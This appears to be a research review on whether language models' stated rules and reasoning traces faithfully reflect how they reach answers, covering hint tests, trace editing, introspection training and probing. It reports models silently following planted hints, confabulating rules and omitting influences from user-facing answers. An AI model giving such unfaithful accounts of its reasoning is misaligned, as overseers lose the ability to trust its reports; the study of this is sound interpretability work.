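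o3 may not use the same rule every time it attempts a puzzle. Across all its text-mode runs, it stated the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 test cases (86%), compared with 57% in the single run behind the table. An unintended rule in one run is weak evidence that the model can't find the intended one.

If models rely on the digits, changing the code should hurt them. The team tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, replacing each digit with a symbol such as "!" or "&", in two runs on each of two sets of puzzles:

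| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and suggest that training on ARC tasks has overfitted models to the usual code. The drop shows that the model depends on the format to some extent, but it doesn't show that the model was using the numerical order of the colours, because a table of punctuation marks may be harder to read for other reasons. Shuffling the ten digits among the colours would be a cleaner test, since it changes the order but keeps the format.

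### When an unintended rule is a fair answer

An unintended rule can still be correct. Beger and colleagues label these rules "correct-unintended", and the label fits because the prompt asked for a common rule that maps the input grids to the output grids, which these rules do. In text mode, the prompt showed tables of digits and never mentioned colours, so a model that sorts the digits by size has not broken any instruction. Any fault may lie with a designer who chose examples that allow both rules. The same thing happened with GPT-5 on O'Brien and colleagues' altered arithmetic when it had seen only one example.

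This is a good reply to the claim that the model failed to find a rule, but it helps less with predicting what the model will do on the next puzzle, since the two rules will eventually give different answers. Some of the unintended rules are also hard to defend as natural readings of the examples, let alone the simplest ones. For a puzzle about picking out one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 wrote a five-step procedure that drops the background cells from every row, shifts the rest to the left, and looks for the shortest repeating unit in each direction. In another puzzle, the answer seems to be a line either along the top or down the right side, depending on the orientation of the shapes. o3 instead chose based on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell, a rule that would be right about half the time.

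### Agreement between the rule and the grid

To check whether the rules the models wrote reflected how they got their answers, Beger and colleagues looked at whether each rule described the grid that came with it. In text mode, the rule described the grid in 98.1% of o3's cases, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. The figures for visual mode were also above 90%. They take this as evidence that the rules generally reflect the models' reasoning, but say they can't be certain.

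The figures show that the stated rule is consistent with the grid, but not that it produced the grid. Suppose a model in the toy task answers 8 on (8, 3, 6) because it took the first number, then reports that it took the largest. The report is false even though it fits the answer. When several rules give the same grid, as in puzzles where an unintended rule leads to the right grid, agreement between the stated rule and the grid doesn't show which rule the model used.

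Wrong grids are more informative than correct ones, because an odd rule and an odd grid rarely match by accident. o3 got about 24% of the text-mode grids wrong. Since its rule and grid disagreed in only 1.9% of all cases, roughly nine in ten of the wrong grids must have matched their rules. The rules and grids are therefore connected, but the model could have derived either one from the other. It could work out the grid by some other means, then describe how the output differs from the input. The rule comes before the grid in the reply, but this is weak evidence that the model found the rule first, because these models do most of their work in a reasoning trace before the reply begins.

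The standard of agreement also seems to have been loose in visual mode. o3 stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid in nearly 20% of visual cases, yet its agreement score in that mode was 97.4%. The annotators must have accepted many wrong grids that looked like the result of applying the stated rule to a misread picture. This is a reasonable way to judge, but it makes high agreement easier to reach.

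*Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, a poster by Beger, Fu and colleagues from the same project, gives an example of the risk in relying on agreement. On what appears to be the same top-and-bottom puzzle, o3 drew the right grid, but its stated rule was to delete every coloured region that touches the edge of the grid, which fails on two of the three demonstrations. Either o3 never checked the rule against the demonstrations or it got the grid in some other way, and we can't tell which from the correct grid. In the table above, 6.3% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that failed on the demonstrations.

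In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people, too, often have little direct access to the causes of their own judgements, and explain them by whatever cause seems plausible. In one of their studies, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude explained a sum by the schoolbook method of carrying the one, although its circuits had computed the sum differently. Both explanations were sensible and fit the answers.

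### Stating a rule and acting on it

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked for the rule and the behaviour separately, which gives a more demanding comparison. In their benchmark, Hero's Journey, a model plays a text adventure in which, for example, it has to buy the right weapon before facing a guardian. Records of earlier adventures show which weapons beat which guardians, but not why. In one version, the guardian's class and role each have a number, and the sum is the size of the weapon needed. A ranger (2) who is also a berserker (1) requires a size 3 weapon. In other versions, the hidden rule determines an extra step, such as a ritual, and when to perform it. The records always contain enough information to work out the rule.

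A wrong choice costs the model an attempt. If going through all the options would take n attempts and the model succeeds on attempt t,

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Efficiency is 1 for success on the first attempt and 0 for success on the last. With five options, success on the second attempt gives 0.375. The main score multiplies average efficiency by the success rate. In a separate prompt, the model receives the records again and describes the rule, and another language model grades the description. Two human raters agreed with its grades about as well as they agreed with each other.

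Across six models and eight kinds of task, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.54. For people it was 0.85, though only seven took part. Each of the 48 points in the models' correlation is one model's average on one kind of task, so the correlation could arise because some models are better at everything, or because some tasks are easier on both scores. It doesn't show that, in any particular game, a model acted on the rule it stated.

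Some models also did well without being able to state the rule. In one weapon task, the guardian's class decides the weapon unless the guardian has one particular role, which always calls for the same weapon. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 for its actions on this task and 0.00 for stating the rule, while Llama 4 scored 0.48 and 0.00. GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern on a task where class decides the extra step and role decides its timing, scoring 0.42 for stating the rule and only 0.03 for acting on it.

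Zheng and colleagues think much of the success without a rule comes from copying. Because there are few options, a model that picks a weapon it has seen in the records will often be right. They tested this on two models by varying the number of records. On most tasks, performance improved until there were just enough records to determine the rule, then levelled off, as expected if the models were finding the rule. But on a task where the guardian's class decides whether role controls the weapon's size or its colour, performance peaked while there were still too few records, then fell. Performance on this task followed the score a model would get by guessing among the weapons it had seen.

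A model may also score zero for stating the rule partly because of how the question is worded. In the prompt printed in the paper, the researchers ask what determines which *item* each guardian needs, which suits the weapon tasks but not the extra-step tasks. If they used this prompt for both, the wording could help explain why the correlation was only 0.36 on the extra-step tasks. It doesn't explain the Gemini and Llama results, which come from a weapon task.

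### Training models to report their own decisions

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people's explanations were often no better than an onlooker's guess. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) turn this concern into a condition that nobody should be able to pass a test of self-knowledge using only the input. They re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models or better. When the researchers made the labels arbitrary, so that the meaning of the text no longer helped to predict them, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. Asking a model to state its rule for a grid puzzle does not meet the condition, because anyone could write a rule from the demonstrations alone.

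Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got round the problem with random preferences. They made up 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats that differ in floor area, ceiling height and three other attributes. Each character has five random weights between −100 and 100, and prefers the option with the higher score:

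score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the value of an attribute, put on a common scale. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights each model was actually using from its new choices, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. Common sense is no help here, because Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

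The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, which had not learned the preferences, had almost no correlation with the estimated weights. The researchers then trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. This training also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation reported for people on a comparable task is about 0.80.

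These reports of a rule are at least partly accurate. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, and one of 0.75 for about 56%. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models produce the reports by introspection. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe themselves in matching ways, in which case the reports come from stored knowledge and not from observing the decision. The models had also learned each preference from dozens of training examples, rather than having just worked out a rule from three grids.

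*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) checked a model's reports against experiments on the model. In one test, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and measured whether removing it changed Qwen3-8B's answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and what it would become. In another test, they replaced some of the model's activations with those from a different sentence and trained a copy to predict the effect on the output. The table gives the share of predictions that were right in every part.

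| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had arranged for the hint to matter in about half. A model's unprompted claim that it ignored a hint is therefore very weak evidence. With training, Qwen explained itself better than Llama explained it, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that Qwen has special access to its own workings. They may be right, but a copy of Qwen also tends to give the same answers as Qwen, so it could predict a hint's effect by, in effect, answering the question with and without the hint. Its predictions could then be accurate without describing how Qwen reached its answers. Li and colleagues say that where the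 stakes are high, researchers must always check such reports by more rigorous methods.

An accurate report can still have the wrong cause, and Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a way to detect this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They call a report *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes. They trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on random preferences like Macbeth's, and saved it at several points. For much of its training, the model followed a rule that it could not describe accurately. After 1,000 steps, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

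The difference seems to depend partly on where the network stores the preferences. In a smaller, 40-layer model, training all the layers gave good choices but poor reports, while training only the first 10, 15 or 20 gave much better reports. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words can use the preferences only if these are available early enough.

They then made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same new character's preferences from the same data and chose well, but only one reported the preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every component of the newly trained part contributed to its choices and to its reports. If the same components produce both, the two sets of estimates should be similar. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, the average similarity was 0.34 for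 the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. As a check, they switched on only the components that mattered most for one behavior and measured how much of the other behavior this restored. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to restore the same amount.

This is better evidence of a shared cause than any comparison of words with answers, and it doesn't require anyone to read the report. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method can distinguish the groups but often can't classify a single model. A high score is good evidence that a model's reports are accurate, but a low score is little evidence either way, because some accurate models also scored low. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which reports its rule accurately through a process unrelated to how it chooses.

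## Reasoning traces written before the answer

Models gave most of the reports described so far after making their decision or in a separate conversation, so the reports could not have influenced the decision. A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. The model computes each new token from the question and everything it has written so far, so writing the trace can be part of how the model reaches its answer.

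A transformer produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence, however long the input is. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model can get past this limit only by writing a token and reading it back in the next pass. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the trace as the state of a computation, which the tokens carry from one pass to the next. On this view, the tokens can carry this state even if they don't mean what they appear to mean in English.

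Suppose a model answers 8 on (8, 3, 6) after writing "The largest number is 8." The trace is *readable* because anyone can understand it. It is *causally used* if changing it changes the answer, for example if the model answers 6 when a tester edits the sentence to "The largest number is 6." It is *complete* if it includes everything that affected the answer. If the model also chose 8 because it came first, the trace is incomplete. A trace can have one of these properties without the others, and different tests check for different properties.

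### Planting a hint

Hint tests check whether a trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an expert's supposed opinion. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their traces. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models in the same way, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

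Young ran a larger version on 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered every question without a hint. It then answered again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option, for example a Stanford professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer or a stolen answer key. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted it as influenced, and another model judged whether the trace relied on the hint:

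faithfulness rate = influenced answers with the hint acknowledged in the trace ÷ all influenced answers

Models acknowledged the influence in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

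The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. A second method, a keyword search followed by a panel of models for the unclear cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. So none of these numbers measures a model's faithfulness in general.

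Some "influenced" answers may also be unrelated to the hint, since a model unsure between two options may switch for other reasons. *CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test. It keeps only questions the model answers correctly without the hint, and makes them open-ended so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

A mention of a cue in the reasoning trace is useful evidence that the model used it, but the lack of a mention is weaker evidence that it didn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model used a cue, and that a model never claims to have used a cue it didn't use. If models that use a cue acknowledge it 69.7% of the time, a trace that doesn't mention the cue lowers the chance to about 23%. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 25%, it lowers the chance only to about 43%.

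A model can mention a cue in its reasoning trace without recording a decision to follow it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether 15 open-weight models, including several released in 2026, recorded such decisions. They gave each model a question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's views. The signs appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. When an answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the model had written in its trace that it would tailor the answer.

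All 15 models acknowledged the cue in their reasoning traces less often when it came from a tool, even though the wording was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also acknowledged the cue less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material. A trace that looks complete in a chat may therefore be incomplete when the same model works as an agent.

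It's less clear how many of the silent cases were failures to report a decision. In each condition, 43% to 58% of the answers matched the cue. Every question came with cues for both opposing sides, so a model that ignored the cue but still took a side would often match it by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue. Some chance matches probably remain, and if models use tool results less, these matches could explain part of the difference between the two sources.

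### Editing and cutting the trace

A tester can find out whether a trace affects the model's answer by changing the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, so on the science questions the model had mostly settled on an answer before writing anything.

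The researchers also inserted mistakes into the trace and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model went on to compute 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model was clearly using the trace. Replacing the whole trace with dots made the model no more accurate than giving it no trace, so the benefit didn't come just from having more tokens to process.

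A trace that fails these tests can still be accurate. Lanham and colleagues point out that a model may settle on an answer first and then correctly describe how it got there. A trace that passes may not improve the answer. On a set of logic questions, the model relied on its trace more than it did on any other task except algebra, but the trace raised its accuracy by only one percentage point.

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their traces in most tasks, but this doesn't seem to be a general effect of size. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes later work where reliance depended more on how much computation a problem needed and whether the model had been trained for reasoning.

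Newer models write much longer traces, and parts of them may have no effect on the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics problems and looked for the point in each trace where the model would already give its final answer if made to stop. The researchers then corrupted numbers before or after that point. At a corruption level of 20%, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the errors came before the point, and in 95% when they came after it. In the later part, the model often appeared to question or recheck its answer. If a model writes "let me check this rule against the second example", a tester can't assume that the check could have changed the answer.

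Experiments by He and colleagues show that such tests can easily mislead. They had four open reasoning models finish their traces, edited the traces, and then made the models answer immediately. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points. The models only needed to find the sentence that stated the answer, so this small change doesn't show that the order of the argument is unimportant. When Qwen3-32B got the first half of its traces on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it answered 33.3% of the problems correctly, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38.3% of the problems.

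Editing a finished trace tests how the model takes its answer from the trace, but reveals little about how it worked the answer out. Inserting a mistake and letting the model continue, as Lanham and colleagues did, reveals more because the model has to build on the altered step.

### Traces with the wrong content

Another approach is to change the traces a model learns from. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30-cell mazes. The training traces recorded each step of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could replay a model's trace and check every step. Some models learned from correct traces, some from traces that belonged to other mazes, and some from paths without traces.

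The models that learned from other mazes' traces never produced a valid trace, but they did slightly better than the models that learned from correct traces. Both did far better than the models without traces. A trace can evidently help a model for reasons unrelated to what it appears to describe, though those reasons are unclear.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on artificial word problems and got a very different result. In these problems, some quantities depend on others, and all arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 = 16. A program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations.

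| Traces in training | Mazes | Word problems, 15 operations | Word problems, 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| From other problems | 83.3% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 10.0% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Always answering zero would score about 15% on the word problems, so on the longer ones irrelevant traces were no better than no trace, and trace content did matter. Models with irrelevant traces still solved nearly all problems of up to four operations, presumably because they could do these without a trace. The maze result holds for mazes, but it doesn't show that trace content is unimportant in general.

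A trace can help a model solve problems without being a correct derivation. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the tokens in the first 30% of sentences of each training trace. The model trained on these traces wrote a similar jumble before its readable steps, so none of its traces passed the check. It still solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without traces.

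Models that had seen only correct traces also began to produce invalid ones on harder problems. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. About half of these invalid traces had correct arithmetic and form but used the wrong quantities. For example, if two quantities both equal 21, a model can add the wrong one and still get the right total, so an unintended rule can produce a correct result even within a single step.

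One bad step makes a whole trace invalid under this check, so an invalid trace may still record most of the work. But traces may be especially weak evidence on unfamiliar tasks, because both studies found that correct answers were less likely to come with valid traces as problems grew longer than those in training. In the maze study, the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 87.9% on familiar lengths to 51.8% on the longest. Reinforcement learning lowered this share for some models. In one case, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

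In larger language models, too, a right answer is poor evidence of a faithful trace. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistent link between its measure of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct. But it did find that the more an answer depended on steps that should not have supported it, the less certain the model tended to be, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.88.

Puduppully and colleagues also used a kind of separating input to test whether the traces are evidence of planning. Their models usually computed only the quantities that the question needed, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the models planned ahead. However, the question in training always asked for the last quantity in the chain, so a model could produce the same traces by following a different rule, "compute everything leading to the last quantity".

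When the researchers asked about an earlier quantity instead, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on standard 20-operation problems, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on problems with more irrelevant information. Most of the extra steps led towards the last quantity, as the other rule predicts. But more than 90% of the traces had no unnecessary steps, so the models seem to have mostly followed the question, with some tendency to work towards the last quantity.

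### A shortcut planted in the trace

A model can also use its trace incorrectly. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 6 (the last digit of 16), and adds 1 to get 7.

One study compared an ordinary model with a recursive one. The ordinary model writes all the steps into one long trace and can read all of it. The recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, solves it there, and passes only the result back, so it can't see the rest of the work.

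The researchers then planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, every expression had the form

add(square(square(Z)), Y)

where Z is a nested expression with some value z. They chose Y so that the final answer always equalled z. If z is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which becomes 1, and Y is 2, so the answer is 3. A model can follow the intended rule and do the arithmetic, or it can copy z from earlier in the trace. Both give the right answer on every training example.

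At test time, the researchers chose Y differently. With z = 3 and Y = 5, for example, the right answer is 6, but copying gives 3. The ordinary model was right on 7.0% of these expressions and gave the copied value on 92.7%. The table shows the results for all six shortcuts, each tested on 300 expressions.

| Shortcut visible in the full trace | Ordinary model, right answers | Ordinary model, shortcut answers | Recursive model, right answers |
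|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a nested expression | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Number in a hidden intermediate step | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three intermediate results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three intermediate results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Sum of the positions where a result is 0 | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

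The ordinary model scored at least 99.7% in every case on expressions like those in training, so neither its answers nor a neat series of steps would have revealed the problem. An editing test could also have misled the tester, because the model did use its trace and changing z would have changed the answer, even though the answer came from the wrong part of the trace.

A model guessing digits at random would match any of the first five shortcuts only about 10% of the time, so these results are strong. They don't show how often large language models do this, because the networks had only about 10 million parameters and the researchers made each shortcut work on every training example. But researchers could use a similar test on larger models, changing only the text around a subproblem and checking whether the answer changes.

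### When a model needs its trace

The case for trusting a trace is strongest when the model can't do the task without one. If the answer requires more sequential steps than the model can do in a single pass, it has to write some of the intermediate results in the trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which summarises several earlier studies, reports that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well.

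He et al. make the first part of this argument precise. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any computation can reach on it if its depth stays fixed as the input gets longer. They prove that if a tester replaces a transformer's trace with something that doesn't depend on the trace's content, such as filler, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

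The main example is like tracking an object that has 60 possible orientations. The input is a list of rotations, and the task is to name the final orientation. For long enough lists, no computation of fixed depth does better than guessing, which is right 1/60 of the time (1.67%). Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation got every list right, up to 128 rotations. When filler or random tokens replaced this trace, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%.

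The limit depends on the size of the model. Without a trace, a two-layer network could track about 8 rotations, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. Large language models have many more layers, so this theorem guarantees that they need a trace only for long problems.

In practice, models often need a trace even on much shorter problems. When the rotation problem was given in words with only four rotations, Qwen3-32B got 62% right with its full trace. Without the trace, none of the Qwen3 models tested got more than 3%. They did equally badly on related problems that a single pass can solve in principle, so the theorem alone can't explain the failure. The models apparently hadn't learned to solve these problems in a single pass.

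The same method gives an estimate for ordinary mathematics problems, where nobody knows the ceiling. Replacing the trace with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on the 2024 AIME. The odd input could explain part of the drop, but four different kinds of replacement gave similar results. The models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500 without a trace, and the argument that the model needed the trace doesn't apply to those problems.

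There is good evidence that models need their traces for long calculations, multi-step word problems and competition mathematics. But this doesn't show that people can interpret those traces correctly. He and colleagues state that their theorems don't require the trace to be faithful or readable, and Puduppully and colleagues' scrambled traces were useful even though they were neither.

Even when a model needs its trace to solve a problem, the trace can leave out something important. Copying a hinted answer takes very little computation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. This would explain how a model can depend on its trace for hard problems and still fail to mention a hint. Finding a rule may sometimes take similarly little computation. A model could recognise a familiar pattern in a grid puzzle in a single pass, then need a long trace to apply it. The trace would then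 be better evidence of how the model applied the rule than of why it chose that rule.

### Hidden and summarised traces

Many providers don't return the trace itself. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating these tokens as thoughts, notes that production models may show users only a summary. The model didn't use this summary to compute its answer, so the summary has the same weakness as an explanation given afterwards. It may be accurate, but it can easily omit an odd cue or a rule that the model tried and abandoned.

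By a rough keyword count, the models in Young's data mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their traces but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of traces and in none of its answers, so a tester who saw only the answers would have concluded that it never acknowledged its hints. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt had asked for a choice between four options, so a short answer that doesn't explain how the model reached it isn't necessarily an attempt to hide anything.

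Without the real trace, a tester also can't cut it short, insert a mistake or replace it with filler, and so can't directly test whether the model used it. Checking the steps is also harder. He and colleagues point out that a model can check a trace in one pass only if each step follows easily from earlier ones, and a summary usually leaves gaps between steps. The tester can still plant a hint and see whether the answer changes, or use separating inputs, since both methods need only the answers. With open-weight models, the tester has the full trace and can also look at the activations that produced it.

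## Probes that decode a rule from internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. To probe for the largest number in the toy task, the researcher runs the model on several hundred of the 1,000 lists, records an activation h for each, and labels it with the list's largest number. A linear probe then computes

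probabilities of the ten digits = softmax(Ah + b)

where A holds one row of weights for each digit, b holds one constant for each digit, and softmax turns the ten resulting scores into probabilities. The researcher fits A and b to these lists, then measures the probe's accuracy on the remaining ones.

The probe's accuracy needs a baseline. A probe that always answered 9 would be right on 27.1% of the lists. A probe that could read only the first number could reach 43.1%, because a high first number is often the largest in the list.

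If the probe gets every new list right, the activation contains enough information to identify the largest number, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But the model may still answer with the first number.

The model may not even have compared the numbers. Suppose the activation just records the input as 30 values, ten for each position, with a 1 for the digit that is there and 0 for the others. A linear probe can then give each digit k the score

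(how many of the three numbers equal k) − 3 × (how many are greater than k)

For the list (3, 8, 6), the probe gives 8 a score of 1, 9 a score of 0, and every other digit a negative score. The largest number in a list always gets the highest score, so the probe is right on every list, but the probe itself is comparing the numbers.

### Random labels as a control

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a way to check how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

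selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored about the same on the real tags, 97.3%, but it also scored 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

Low selectivity means we can't tell whether the probe relied on something else, as Barez and colleagues explain. The information may still be present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. An activation that identifies a word may make any tag attached to that word easy to recover.

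A control is useful only if it tests for the shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a reasoning trace would lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the trace succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they were using more than position.

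In the toy task, random labels would not reveal a probe that compares the numbers itself, because it would fail on those labels and so have high selectivity. A better control would be to train the same kind of probe on the input itself, or on the activations of an untrained copy of the network. If that probe still finds the largest number, success on the trained model shows little about what the model computes.

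### Information that a model does not use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe can read by removing that information and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe on its final activations, deleted the part of each activation that the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted random parts of the same size.

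| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could tell fairly well where phrases started, but removing this information did not make BERT any worse at predicting words. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction, although six is a small sample. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the result shows only that the last step of the prediction did not need them.

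A probe can also miss something the model must have worked out. Barman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to add numbers of up to 15 digits, then probed its activation just before the answer for the last digits of both inputs and of their sum. They did the same for a second version, which also received a numerical encoding of each input and had extra training to represent features such as carries and the length of the answer.

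| | Ordinary training | With numerical training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: last digit of first number | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| Probe: last digit of second number | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Probe: last digit of sum | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Right sums, up to 15 digits | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| Right sums, 16–17 digits | 0.1% | 26.7% |
| Right sums, 18–19 digits | 0.0% | 0.1% |

In the ordinary model, a linear probe decoded the sum's last digit only slightly more often than the 10% expected from guessing. Yet this model got 94.4% of sums in its training range right, so it must have worked out the last digit somewhere. It may do so only after it has started writing the answer, or the activation may encode the digit in a form that a linear probe can't read.

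In the second version, the sum's last digit was easy to decode, but accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers. Better access to the right information was evidently not enough to make addition work on them. Barman and colleagues conclude only this, since the model may also have trouble representing longer numbers. The probes also used only numbers below 1,000, so they don't show whether the last digit was still decodable on the 18-digit sums that the model got wrong.

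### A network with a vector for each task

In most networks, nobody knows in advance where to look for the rule. Vision ARC, a network that Keya Hu and colleagues designed for grid puzzles, provides a place to look by giving each task its own *task vector*, a list of 512 trainable numbers that the network receives along with the input grid. Training adjusts these vectors together with the network's 18 million weights. All tasks share the weights, so each vector should come to hold whatever distinguishes its task from the others.

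A new puzzle has no vector yet, so the original method starts with a random one, then trains both the vector and the whole network on the puzzle's demonstrations. This is a form of *test-time training*, which means updating a model's weights or a task vector using examples from the task it is being tested on.

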